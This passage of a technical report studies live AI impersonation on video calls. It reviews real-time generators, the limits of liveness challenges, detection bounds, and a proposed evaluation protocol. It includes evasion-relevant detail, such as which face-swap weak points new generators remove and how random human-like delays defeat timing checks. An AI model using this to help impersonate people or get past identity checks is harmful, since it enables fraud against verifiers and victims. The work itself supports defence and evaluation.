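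Wan-Streamer is full-duplex, meaning it takes in sound and video while producing its own. The generated caller can nod while the other person is speaking and cut its reply short when interrupted.

The model combines these techniques in a cycle that repeats every 160 milliseconds, the length of four video frames. It takes in the latest sound and picture from the other party, updates its record of the conversation and predicts the next piece of text. It then turns random noise into the next 160 milliseconds of voice and video together, so the lips and the speech come from the same calculation. It sends this output to the other party and adds it to the record, and the next piece continues from it.

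A model that builds on its own output can drift, because each new piece starts from one that already contains errors. Cao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this while preparing training data for *Duo*, a similar system released in November. They generated a one-minute video call in ten blocks, starting each from the final frame of the previous one. By the last block, the picture had lost 34 of 255 brightness levels and the faces had developed exaggerated textures. Wan-Streamer's developers counter drift by training the student on long stretches of its own output, so that it learns to continue from output that contains errors.

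### What the 200 milliseconds cover

Wan-Streamer 0.1 produced video at 192 by 336 pixels and 25 frames per second, with a model-side delay of about 200 milliseconds. A month later, *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026), by largely the same team, reported 640 by 368 pixels with the same delay. That is 3.7 times as many pixels, but just over a quarter of the number in a 720p video call.

The developers kept the delay down by adding hardware. Version 0.1 used two graphics processors (GPUs), one to follow the conversation and decode the output, and one to generate new sound and video. Version 0.2 still uses one GPU for the first job but spreads the second over a group of GPUs. The developers don't say how many GPUs are in the group.

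The 200 milliseconds exclude network delay. The developers assume, but did not measure, a further 350 milliseconds for the round trip, which brings the total to about 550. Their assumption ignores any slowdown from limited bandwidth.

The measurement starts only when a 160-millisecond unit of input is complete. If a question ends just after a unit begins, almost 160 milliseconds pass before the measurement starts, so the total would range from about 550 to 710 milliseconds. This includes only processing time. Neither report measures the actual pause between a person's question and the model's answer, which also depends on when the model starts to speak.

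In a puppeteered call, the software's delay adds to the time the impostor needs to hear and react, which is probably one reason the Brno volunteers were slower with a face swap. With a fully generated caller, the model's delay replaces human reaction time, so the caller need not be slower than a genuine person.

### Delay and hardware in AVTR-1 and Duo

*AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) is more modular. A separate voice agent listens to the user and produces the spoken reply, and AVTR-1 only animates a portrait to match. Anyone can download its model and serving software.

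In ten exchanges with each of two commercial voice agents, AVTR-1's streaming software added an average of 390 milliseconds to replies from one and 454 to replies from the other. The end-to-end figure of 1,757 milliseconds is an estimate that combines the 454 with typical published values for everything else, including 1,090 for the voice agent. Because the voice agent accounts for most of the estimated delay, speeding it up could shorten the pause more than generating the face faster.

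They also measured how long the avatar keeps talking after the voice agent signals an interruption. The averages were 363 and 393 milliseconds. This is a first indication of how quickly a generated caller might obey a sudden command to stop speaking, the challenge that PITCH did not test. The figures exclude network delay and the time the voice agent takes to notice the interruption.

Duo, the newest of these systems, works in longer units of 17 frames, or 0.71 seconds. Processing takes 330 to 650 milliseconds, and decoding the first frames takes about 30 more. If the other person finishes speaking early in a unit, Duo must also wait for the rest of it, so the total delay ranges from roughly 0.4 to 1.4 seconds.

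| System | Picture | Hardware | Reported delay | Left out of that figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-Streamer 0.1 | 192 × 336, 25 frames per second | 2 GPUs | 0.2 s | Network, wait for a 0.16 s unit |
| Wan-Streamer 0.2 | 640 × 368, 25 frames per second | 1 GPU plus a group | 0.2 s | Network, wait for a 0.16 s unit |
| InteractiveAvatar | 1024 × 576, 27 frames per second | Several H100 GPUs | 2.6 s | Not specified |
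| AVTR-1 | 25 frames per second | 1 GPU for the face | 0.39 to 0.45 s | Voice agent, network to the user |
| Duo | 768 × 576, 24 frames per second | 8 GPUs | 0.33 to 0.65 s | First decoding, wait for a 0.71 s unit |

The delays can't be used to rank the systems because each developer started and stopped the clock at different points. The hardware column is a better guide to who could use such a system. Duo runs on a server with eight GPUs, whereas AVTR-1 ran in real time on two of the four consumer graphics cards its developers tested. On a fast data-centre card, AVTR-1 ran at 2.8 times real time, which might be enough for two calls at once. Yang, Jiang and Liao's *BASE* (2026), another system designed to work with any voice model, runs on two consumer GPUs but draws a 3D character instead of generating video of a real person.

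### Vidu S2 and live editing

Some new generators still use a performer. *Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents two models. The Avatar model generates a character from a picture, speech and instructions. The Editing model alters an incoming live video, and can replace the person, their clothes or the room behind them. Using the Editing model to pose as another person is still puppeteered impersonation, but the model can change the hair, body and clothes, which an ordinary face swap leaves alone.

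The Editing model ties each output frame to the input frame from the same moment, so the new person moves as the performer does. Zhang and colleagues don't give a delay for either model. They note that delay is more noticeable in live editing because users can compare the result with their own movements, but a verifier at the other end of a call can't make that comparison.

Trained evaluators compared the Editing model's output with that of two commercial editors in 150 cases. The model's average consistency score was 3.56, against 2.59 and 1.67 for the others. The comparison of the Avatar model with three commercial products is harder to interpret. The preference rates that Zhang and colleagues discuss, such as 57.1%, 71.4% and 85.7%, are all multiples of one seventh, so some comparisons may rest on as few as seven judgements. With only seven, even a unanimous result would be consistent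 with a true preference rate of about 65%.

### Likeness to a particular person

An impostor needs to look and sound like a specific person, which is different from looking the same throughout a call. Duo passed a check of visual identity stability in all 30 test conversations, meaning that no caller visibly turned into somebody else, though with so few cases the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The check didn't compare the caller with a real person. Wan-Streamer's developers judged picture quality only by looking at examples, and neither of their reports includes a test of likeness in face or voice.

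AVTR-1 has the most relevant measurement. Its developers used it to recreate one participant in each of 184 recorded conversations, and face-recognition software gave the results an average similarity of 0.94 to the real participants, where 1 is a perfect match. A high score is unsurprising because the system starts from a picture of the same person. The participant's real recorded speech drove the animation, so the test didn't involve a cloned voice or a live exchange. No one who knew the participants judged the results.

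A verifier might also take well-timed nods as a sign of a real person. Kravtsov and colleagues therefore measured how much a speaker's words and tone help predict the listener's movements, beyond what the listener's earlier behaviour and the speaker's movements predict. Real listeners scored 0.72 and AVTR-1 scored 0.57, with widely overlapping margins of error. Animation programs that didn't receive the other person's speech scored close to zero. A high score means the movements depend on the speech, though they may still look odd.

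A caller's answers can also reveal that it is generated. Human evaluators judged that Duo gave a relevant answer in 22 of 30 conversations. It had trouble with jokes, odd remarks and meanings that depended on both the words and the picture. In one conversation, a user sitting indoors complained that they had just unlocked a shared bike when it started to rain, and Duo advised them to hold off on riding. A verifier might find such an answer suspicious or assume that the caller wasn't paying attention.

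### Hands, hats and other physical requests

InteractiveAvatar provides the closest evidence on how generated callers respond to requests for an action. Its language model interprets what the user says and writes two instructions, one for the movement and one for the pose to hold afterwards. When a user asks the time, the avatar can look at its watch as it answers. Song and colleagues tested it on 500 videos in which the action changed at set times. Its output matched the instructions slightly better than the output of seven other systems.

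The InteractiveAvatar paper also reports that large movements may degrade the picture, especially when they take the avatar far from its starting pose. An object that wasn't in the first frame may appear abruptly, and a generated object may gradually disappear. GOTCHA's judges also saw objects vanish, but there the face swap was covering a real hand, whereas InteractiveAvatar has to generate the object and then keep it in a limited memory.

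Vidu S2's Avatar model can generate an avatar that picks up a mug or takes off a hat and puts it back on. A second model checks the generated frames and rewrites the instructions if the action isn't complete. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often particular actions succeed or how long a correction takes, and a verifier might see the failed first attempt before the correction.

AVTR-1 is much more limited. It describes each frame's movement with 42 numbers for the head's rotation, brows, eyes and mouth, so it cannot raise a hand. Sound alone drives its movements, with no separate input for an instruction such as "turn left". Its developers trained it on videos of unobstructed faces, and they suppress extreme expressions and head turns, the kinds of movement that many challenges require.

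Cao and colleagues made a similar choice when they removed singing and whispering from the live-stream recordings in Duo's training data. Duo may still be able to whisper, because it also learned from other data and started from a pretrained generator. Neither Duo's developers nor Wan-Streamer's tested how their systems respond to unexpected physical requests.

### Calls of many minutes

The published tests of live generators are far shorter than the half-hour call in the Hong Kong trading-company fraud. Evaluators rated Vidu S2's Avatar model on videos of up to 90 seconds, and its public benchmark lasted up to three minutes. Zhang and colleagues assembled clips of about ten minutes for the Editing model but didn't publish separate results for them. The longest conversation in AVTR-1's test lasted just under six minutes.

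Long calls are difficult partly because a complete record of past sound and video would take too much memory. Duo periodically discards its earlier output and keeps a reference picture of the caller. The picture should help preserve the face, but it wouldn't include a mug the caller picked up later. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that consistency over longer sessions needs broader evaluation.

### Which weak points of face swaps remain

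GOTCHA's challenges exploited particular parts of a face swap, and some of those parts are missing from the new systems:

| Weak point | Wan-Streamer and Duo | AVTR-1 | Vidu S2's Editing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks on the performer's face | No performer | Finds landmarks once, on the target's portrait | No landmark step described |
| Segmentation of a hand in front of the face | No real hand to separate | No hands; separates the avatar from the background | No separate step described |
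| Blending edge | Generates the whole picture | Pastes the generated face back into the target's portrait | Generates the whole picture |
| Frames made separately | Uses earlier output | Bases movement on the last three seconds | Uses earlier output |
| Delay on top of human reaction time | No human reaction | No human reaction | Yes, but size unknown |

Of these systems, AVTR-1 keeps the most of the old design, but its parts work under easier conditions. Its landmark software runs on one still portrait before the call, so nothing the verifier requests can disturb it. The blending edge joins two pictures of the same person, whereas a face swap has to fit the target's face to an impostor's head and lighting.

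Removing a blending step doesn't guarantee clean edges. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a rival live editor left severe blur and ghosting around the person. A model that generates the whole picture can also draw a hand with the wrong number of fingers, an error that a face swap avoids when it leaves the performer's real hand unaltered.

None of these developers tested their systems against a liveness challenge or a deepfake detector. It is therefore unknown whether a caller generated by Wan-Streamer or Duo would pass GOTCHA's challenges, or whether Vidu S2's Editing model would preserve a performer's finger pressed into a cheek.

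## When a challenge no longer separates a person from a generator

Even without tests on fully generated callers, we know from probability theory that once a generator's responses come close to a real person's, there is a limit to how well any challenge can tell the two apart, even with a perfect judge.

### The limit on any judge

Let *P* be the distribution of genuine responses to a challenge, meaning how often genuine callers produce each possible clip of video and sound. Let *Q* be the same for the generator. A judge who sees only the stream flags some set of responses *B* as fake and accepts the rest, so:

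false-alarm rate = *P*(*B*)

detection rate = *Q*(*B*)

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest gap between *P*(*B*) and *Q*(*B*) for any possible set *B*. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It follows directly that:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + distance

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied this inequality to machine-written text and derived a ceiling on the AUC of any detector:

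AUC ≤ ½ + distance − distance²/2

At a distance of 0.02, a judge who wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers can catch at most 3% of fakes, and no judge can have an AUC above 0.52.

Nobody can calculate this distance for real video calls, because that would require knowing how likely every possible clip is. A test can only give a lower bound. The Brno system caught 97.2% of attacks and wrongly rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions, so the distance for its two face swaps was at least about 0.86, subject to the sampling error of a small test. When a detector fails, the distance may still be large, because a better detector might have succeeded. An evaluator can therefore show that a challenge still separates a person from a generator, but can't prove that no possible judge could use it to tell them apart.

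### What more rounds can add

A verifier can ask for several actions in a row. For two independent rounds with distances *d* and *d′*, Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, gives this upper limit:

combined distance ≤ *d* + *d′* − *dd′*

Applying it repeatedly to *k* rounds that each have distance *e* gives:

combined distance ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

Here is what that allows for a generator with noticeable faults and for one that is nearly perfect:

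| | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest distance after four rounds | 0.76 | 0.078 |
| Most fakes caught, with 1% false alarms | 77% | 8.8% |
| Highest AUC | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Most callers judged correctly, if half are fake | 88% | 54% |

The last row uses the standard result that, if genuine and fake callers are equally common, the best possible judge is right with probability ½(1 + total variation distance). *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) restates this result.

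Four rounds reach these ceilings only if the fault never occurs in genuine responses. Suppose the software makes the caller's hand vanish in 30% of rounds, but real hands never vanish. Four rounds then expose 76% of fakes with no false alarms. But faults are often a matter of degree, so genuine responses can look suspicious too. If 65% of fake responses and 35% of genuine ones look suspicious, the distance per round is again 0.3, but four rounds raise it to only 0.44. Kontorovich proves that for symmetrical differences like this one, the combined distance over *k* rounds can't exceed *e*√*k*, where *e* is the distance per round.

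*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) raises the main objection to the claim that detection becomes impossible by showing that, as long as the distance isn't zero, enough independent samples make detection reliable. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) also rejects the impossibility claim for images. The objection is correct, and it helps someone who can examine thousands of posts from one account. It helps much less on a call, because no customer will sit through even 71 rounds, the minimum needed to reach a distance of 0.76 with *e* = 0.02. If the difference is of the symmetrical kind, reaching that distance would take about 3,450 rounds.

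The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since one generator produces every response in a call. If a flaw appears either in all four rounds or in none, the last three rounds add no information and the distance stays at 0.3. This possibility is the best argument for sequences like GOTCHA's, which used four different kinds of challenge.

Dependence can also help the verifier. A generator might produce a natural cough but repeat it exactly when asked again, so the second cough would expose it even though the first did not. For the formula to hold in such cases, *e* has to measure how distinguishable each response is given everything earlier in the call.

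### The conditions for complete failure

A verifier can use what the response looks and sounds like, when it arrives, and anything known from elsewhere. If each distance below takes the earlier items into account, then:

total distance ≤ *d*(response) + *d*(timing) + *d*(outside information)

The total is also at least as large as the distance for any one of these alone. A challenge therefore fails completely when the generator can respond convincingly to everything the verifier might ask, it responds in time, and the verifier knows nothing beyond the stream.

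Choosing challenges at random makes the first condition harder to judge. Suppose a verifier picks from ten challenges, and a generator always fails one but handles the other nine perfectly. The average distance per round is 0.1, whereas it would be 1 if the verifier always picked the one the generator fails. A long list can therefore be weaker than a short one if most of its challenges no longer work. But if the verifier cuts the list to one challenge, attackers only have to solve that one.

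A long list of possible gesture orders helps against recordings. A prepared video of five gestures in a fixed order has a 1 in 120 chance of matching a random order, so the distance is about 0.99. But a generator that can perform all five gestures live can perform them in any order, so adding more orders does not help against it.

### Screen light, gaze and pupils

Some researchers have tried to make the first condition harder to meet by having the verifier cause a physical effect on the caller and check whether it shows up in the video.

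A person on a video call usually sits in front of a screen that lights their face. *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (Gerstner and Farid, 2022) describes how a verifier could change that light and check whether the face changes as expected. Shang and Wu (2020) had already tested screen light in *Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment*. In their experiment, the system accepted 92.5% of genuine users and rejected 94.4% of attackers, but the attackers used reenactment software that is now at least six years old.

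The method in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination* (2024) uses light from whatever is on the shared screen, such as lecture slides, rather than a special light pattern, so it doesn't interrupt the meeting. But it trains a separate model for each user, which requires earlier video of the real person. This could work for a colleague but not for a new bank customer.

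*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) describes a test in which the verifier briefly shows a simple shape on the shared screen and software looks for its reflection in the caller's corneas. The researchers recorded two people on Zoom and made fakes from the recordings with two live deepfake tools. The shape appeared in the real eyes, but the fakes showed almost no correlation with it. They also used simulated data to cover more conditions, but reported no error rates.

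Viewing distance is a practical problem for this method. The researchers' formula gives a reflection of roughly 256 pixels for someone 30 centimetres from a laptop, but only about 16 pixels at 60 centimetres, about where the Brno volunteers sat. Guo and colleagues warn that an attacker could predict a fixed pattern and add it to the fake, so they recommend random and more complex patterns, such as text. But text would be illegible in a 16-pixel reflection. An attacker on the call can also see the pattern as soon as the verifier displays it.

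In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) tested whether gaze could reveal a deepfake without a challenge. People look at the other person's face more while listening than while speaking, so their software compares where the caller seems to be looking with who is talking. They recorded conversations of about 11 minutes between a team member and each of 47 volunteers, then ran two face-swap programs on the recordings.

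Using a minute of video at a time, the detector was 99% accurate against FaceShifter but only 73% accurate against DeepFaceLive. Its 82% accuracy against both together is less impressive than it sounds, because the collection contained two fakes for every genuine recording, so always answering "fake" would have scored about 67%.

Every fake in this experiment started from a real volunteer in a natural conversation. The detector therefore detected how much the software distorted normal eye movements, not whether an impostor looks around differently. It would have little to detect if a face swap reproduced gaze accurately.

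The most ambitious design so far exists only in simulation. Kably (2026), in *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification*, proposes a target that moves and changes brightness unpredictably. In the model, a real eye starts following the target after about 150 milliseconds, and the pupil reacts to the light after about 290. Kably simulated 10,000 trials for each condition and treated a live deepfake as a genuine response with some extra delay. The AUC depended heavily on that delay:

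| Extra delay | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| 10 ms | 0.541 | 0.594 | 0.643 |
| 25 ms | 0.717 | 0.902 | 0.966 |
| 50 ms | 0.947 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With no extra delay, more rounds don't help, which matches the formula when *e* is zero. With a delay of 25 milliseconds they help a great deal, but the simulation assumes that delays vary independently from round to round. Kably warns that a real attacker's hardware may be consistently fast or slow. The same could be true of genuine users. If someone's eyes always react slowly, repeating the test ten times won't average out the delay.

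The design also requires an infrared sensor with a high frame rate. An ordinary call at 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds between frames, which is longer than the delay the verifier needs to measure. Kably acknowledges that timing can't catch an attack in which a live accomplice watches the target and supplies genuine eye movements.

All these signals reach the verifier through the stream, so the limit on any judge applies to them too. An impostor using a face swap still sits in front of a real screen, which lights their face and makes their pupils shrink. If the software preserves these changes, the verifier sees them on the swapped face. The live diffusion face swap that Luo and colleagues described is of a type that already preserves lighting better than older designs.

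A fully generated caller has no physical face for the light to fall on, so the model has to infer the light's effect from the picture it receives. Wan-Streamer takes in the other party's picture, but its developers didn't test whether the generated face responds to changes in light.

### Response time

Timing is useful when the attacker can't avoid a delay, as with the face swaps in the Brno test. But a fully generated caller may have a response ready sooner than a person would, and it can then delay that response to match human timing.

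Suppose the generator needs at least *m* milliseconds to respond, and let *F*(*m*) be the share of genuine callers who respond faster than that. The attacker can choose a delay at random from those typical of people, and respond as soon as possible whenever the chosen delay is too short. The timing then differs from a person's only in those cases, so:

timing distance ≤ *F*(*m*)

If 2% of genuine callers respond in less than *m* milliseconds, timing contributes at most 0.02, no matter how precisely the verifier measures it. Wan-Streamer's estimated delay of 550 to 710 milliseconds would be hard to notice in a gesture that takes several seconds, though it might be too slow for a quick "yes" in conversation.

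The attacker also has to wait a plausible time before answering each request. A caller who takes equally long to give their name and to multiply 17 by 23 would seem odd. The verifier can test for this, but a developer could train a model on human response times as easily as on human faces.

### Secrets, call-backs and signed cameras

The third condition is the one that a better generator can't meet by itself. Suppose the verifier asks for a code word. If there are *N* equally likely words, the attacker gets one guess, and *L* is the chance that the attacker has already learned the word, then:

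share of impostors who pass = *L* + (1 − *L*)/*N*

With 2,000 possible words and a 5% chance of a leak, 5.05% of impostors pass. Nearly all of them pass because of the leak, so a longer list of words would barely improve security.

Family code words and bank security questions leak in different ways. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about identity checks for US government services and analysed 219 Reddit posts. One participant's family agreed on code words after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency call.

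The same participant gave false answers to official security questions, because anyone could find the true ones in obituaries or public databases. False answers are harder to discover, but a user who forgets them can lose access to the account.

A secret word fails as an identity check if its owner gives it away. An impostor can call a bank customer, pose as the bank and ask for the word.

A call-back tests control of a phone instead of knowledge. The verifier hangs up and calls a number already on file, so an impostor would have to answer the target's phone. This would probably have stopped the Arup fraud, since nothing in the police account suggests the fraudsters controlled the chief financial officer's phone.

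A call-back fails if the clerk uses a number that the suspicious caller supplied, or if a fraudster has persuaded the phone company to transfer the target's number. It also fails if the clerk never makes the call, which may well happen when the caller appears to be an impatient boss.

A signed capture device attaches a cryptographic signature to video as it records. If software later replaces the face, the signature no longer matches. This directly addresses injection, but an attacker who extracts a device's signing key can also sign fakes.

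Honest users' signatures would also become invalid whenever meeting software compressed their video or blurred the background, if the signature scheme were a simple one. A system could sign the permitted changes too, but the verifier would then have to trust the software that makes them.

A valid signature also can't tell the verifier what was in front of the camera. A signed video of a photo is still authentic.

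### Robots in front of the camera

A lifelike robot would exploit this gap better than a photo. It could have the target's face, speak in a cloned voice and react to the verifier, and an ordinary camera would record it all without alteration. Chen and Xu (2026) call this attack a *RoboFake*.

Today's face robots can move their lips in time with speech, but most still don't look human. Chen and Xu tested nine public detectors on existing recordings of one such robot. They set each detector to flag 5% of genuine faces in a standard collection. Of the six deepfake detectors, three flagged at least 96% of the robot's frames in the main recordings, one flagged 47%, and two flagged fewer than 7%. One of those last two flagged 99% of frames in a separate ten-second recording of the same robot.

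The three liveness detectors were also inconsistent. One flagged every frame of the physical robot, but also flagged 14% of genuine frames that had gone through similar processing. Another flagged 98% of the robot's frames in the main recordings and none in the separate recording. The third missed most of the robot's frames in both.

The successful detectors were probably reacting to a face that didn't look human. When Chen and Xu hid everything but the face, three of the six deepfake detectors gave the physical robot a higher fake score than a synthetic video of the same robot. A detector that recognised digital synthesis should have given the video the higher score. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well these detectors would handle a realistic robot.

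Chen and Xu also suggest that a realistic robot would pass challenges designed for live deepfakes, because a solid face doesn't produce rendering errors when it turns or when a hand covers it. They didn't test this hypothesis, which also assumes that the robot can perform the requested action. A robot head without arms can't cover its own eye, and silicone may not look like skin when a finger presses into it.

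Robots would also be expensive to use at scale. Each call would occupy one robot, which the attacker would have to build or alter for each target. Robots therefore seem more plausible for attacking a single very valuable target than thousands of bank accounts.

A better defence might be to look for signs of a living body, such as the slight colour changes that blood flow causes in skin. Software could imitate these in an injected video, but a camera that signs its footage would make injection harder. The blood-flow check would also help detect a robot placed in front of that camera, at least until robots can imitate blood flow as well.

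### Callers who cannot perform the challenge

Challenges can wrongly reject genuine users, as happened in the Brno test, and some people can't complete the task at all. A blind person can't follow a moving target or read a prompt on a screen. Kohler and colleagues excluded legally blind people from their gaze experiment. They warn that their detector could mistake people with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, for deepfakes. Even slight glare on glasses made the detector's estimates very inaccurate.

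Oommen and Sharma found that the design of a check can matter more than the type of biometric. One participant found Apple's Face ID much more accessible because it guides the user with sound and vibration. The face check from ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US agencies, relied on visual cues, so blind users needed sighted help. The study didn't test gesture challenges, and a sample of 16 people recruited through mailing lists can't show how common such problems are. But a gesture challenge that gives only visual instructions would exclude the same users.

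Inaccessible checks also weaken security, because people who need a benefit will find another way to get it. Participants described saying their Social Security numbers aloud in public offices because they couldn't use the terminals themselves. Others relied on sighted helpers, who could see their personal information. An evaluation that includes only sighted volunteers would miss these risks.

A provider can offer another way to verify, but attackers can use it too. Suppose 5% of fakes pass the video challenge and 40% pass a phone check for people who can't do the challenge. An attacker will claim to need the phone check, so the pass rate for attackers is 40%. Voice cloning is a particular problem for many of the participants who relied on phone verification, because it threatens the method most accessible to them.

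The solution is to keep the alternative, make it equally strong, and test it just as thoroughly. Call-backs and code words don't require sight. Several participants preferred fingerprints, and one had a good experience with a video call in which a trained agent helped them position their documents. Oommen and Sharma recommend offering several routes, since any single one will exclude somebody.

### What passing a challenge is worth

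The case for keeping challenges is mostly about raising attackers' costs. If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then:

average cost per success = *c*/*p*

If four rounds catch 76% of fakes, the attacker pays about 4.2*c* for each success, compared with 1.08*c* if they catch 7.8%. Even an easy challenge forces attackers to run a live generator instead of using recordings. Firc and colleagues recommend combining short, random actions with passive detection, and retesting the actions as attack tools change.

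This argument weakens as attempts get cheaper. With a fully generated caller, even 4.2 times the original cost might be only a few cents. A bank can compensate by penalizing failure, for instance by locking the account after two failed challenges, but that would also lock out more genuine customers.

The case against challenges is that they give false assurance. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age-verification services for adult websites, found that every service failed against at least one of the attacks tested, including a service that asked users to turn their heads. Checking someone's age differs from checking their identity, but in both cases a completed gesture can make a weak check look convincing.

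How much harm this does depends on what the verifier does after a pass. Suppose a bank's call-backs catch 90% of impostors, and the challenge and the call-back fail independently:

| Procedure | Impostors who get through |
|---|---|
| Call-back only | 10% |
| Challenge that catches 76%, then call-back | 2.4% |
| Challenge that catches 7.8%, then call-back | 9.2% |
| Challenge that catches 76%, no call-back | 24% |
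| Challenge that catches 7.8%, no call-back | 92% |

The weaker challenge helps a little and the stronger one helps a lot, as long as clerks still make the call-back. But if they skip the call-back when someone passes, even the stronger challenge more than doubles the number of successful impostors.

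## Designing an evaluation of live impersonation capability

How well a challenge works depends on the generators attackers can get, so somebody has to measure what each new generator can do. Live impersonation isn't among the few dangerous capabilities listed in the large AI developers' safety policies, and the tests that governments are preparing measure defences.

### Impersonation in developers' safety frameworks

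A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for its most capable models. It typically names a few dangers, describes a worrying level of capability for each, and commits the company to safeguards if a model reaches that level. Impersonation has no such level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) or its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements.

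| Framework | Dangers it covers | Closest to impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | None |
| OpenAI, Governance, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
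| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | None (a separate usage policy covers other harms) |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the dangers covered in 12 developers' policies, and impersonation isn't among them either.

Testing for harmful manipulation is a poor substitute for testing live impersonation. Google's threshold concerns a model that substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour while they interact with it. A fully generated caller who talks a clerk into a transfer might qualify, but a face swap wouldn't, because the human impostor does the persuading. OpenAI is concerned with influence operations and election interference, and prefers to monitor for them after release instead of testing beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for a service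 that runs on OpenAI's computers, but nobody can monitor a model that people have downloaded.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Impersonation is clearly plausible and measurable. Severity is probably the main obstacle. The severe harms in OpenAI's governance framework include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Arup fraud would have had to be 39 times as large to reach $1 billion. Even the FBI's total for all AI-related complaints in 2025 was lower, at $893 million. Fraud causes harm through many small incidents, so it won't meet a threshold for single incidents however large the total becomes.

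The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats impersonation as a present harm. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report found that many tools for making harmful fakes are cheap or free, anonymous, and usable without technical skill. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, also describes growing use of deepfakes in fraud. The law firm Hogan Lovells highlighted the report's finding that there is little evidence on how well most risk management measures work in practice.

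### What developers report about voice models

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety tests of two full-duplex voice models released in July. Red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, tested the models for OpenAI without the product's outer safeguards. The topics included impersonation and voice cloning. OpenAI found the models "policy-compliant by default" on both topics and concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance.

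The card doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, or define what counted as an impersonation. Its finding is useful for judging whether the models follow OpenAI's rules, but it doesn't show whether someone could use them to get past a bank's identity checks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* had already listed unauthorised voice generation among the risks the company evaluated in 2024.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) describes a family of audio models that includes a live speech translator. Google DeepMind ran its frontier safety tests on two models that are more general, found that neither reached a threshold, and concluded that the audio models wouldn't either. The card reports no impersonation test.

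This inference makes sense for weapons, where a model needs broad knowledge and reasoning, but it would not work for impersonation. AVTR-1 only animates portraits, so it would rank near the bottom on a test of general ability, yet it can give a voice agent a live face. A developer would have to test the audio or video model itself.

### Governments' tests of detectors

The UK government is developing a framework that will test deepfake detection tools against fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material, according to its *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. The results are meant to show where detection fails and to set expectations for industry. The Home Office runs the project with several other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*.

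The US Department of Homeland Security is making a similar change to its tests of remote identity checks, which will now explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, September 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Both programmes grade defences, but they could still supply much of what a capability evaluation needs, including laboratories, volunteers and well-measured detectors to test impersonation systems against.

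### Uplift trials and the choice of baseline

Zhang describes three common ways to evaluate misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with the AI system to people who attempt it with conventional tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for rarely including such a comparison. Red teamers also tend to stop once harmful content appears, without checking whether anyone could use it.

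Impersonation is unusually well suited to an uplift trial because researchers can test it from beginning to end, with consent from the people involved, using a real clerk and a payment that transfers no money. Researchers can't let volunteers build a biological weapon, so they study harmless stand-in tasks and have to guess how the results apply to the real one.

The result depends on which tools the comparison group may use. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its threshold on helping novices with biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

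A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose attackers beat a certain challenge 5% of the time, and four successive models raise this to 12%, 19%, 26% and 33%. If a developer worries only about an uplift of ten points over the latest public tools, all four models pass because each adds seven, even though together they add 28. An evaluation should therefore use both a fixed baseline, to measure the total change, and a current one, to measure what the latest release adds.

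### The parts of a protocol

The protocol below is a proposal. Most of its parts come from existing tests:

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Attacker profiles fixed before testing | Zhang |
| Separate scores for finding and repeating an attack | Smart-card evaluation |
| The best attack counts, not the average | Worst-species rule in ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
| Evaluators search for new attacks | CEN/TS 18099 |
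| Groups with and without the new model | Uplift trials |
| Challenges that attackers haven't seen | Adapted from ASVspoof's unseen generators |
| An outcome defined by what the verifier does | New |
| A fixed panel of verifiers | New |
| The budgets, sample sizes and responses to results | New, with illustrative numbers |

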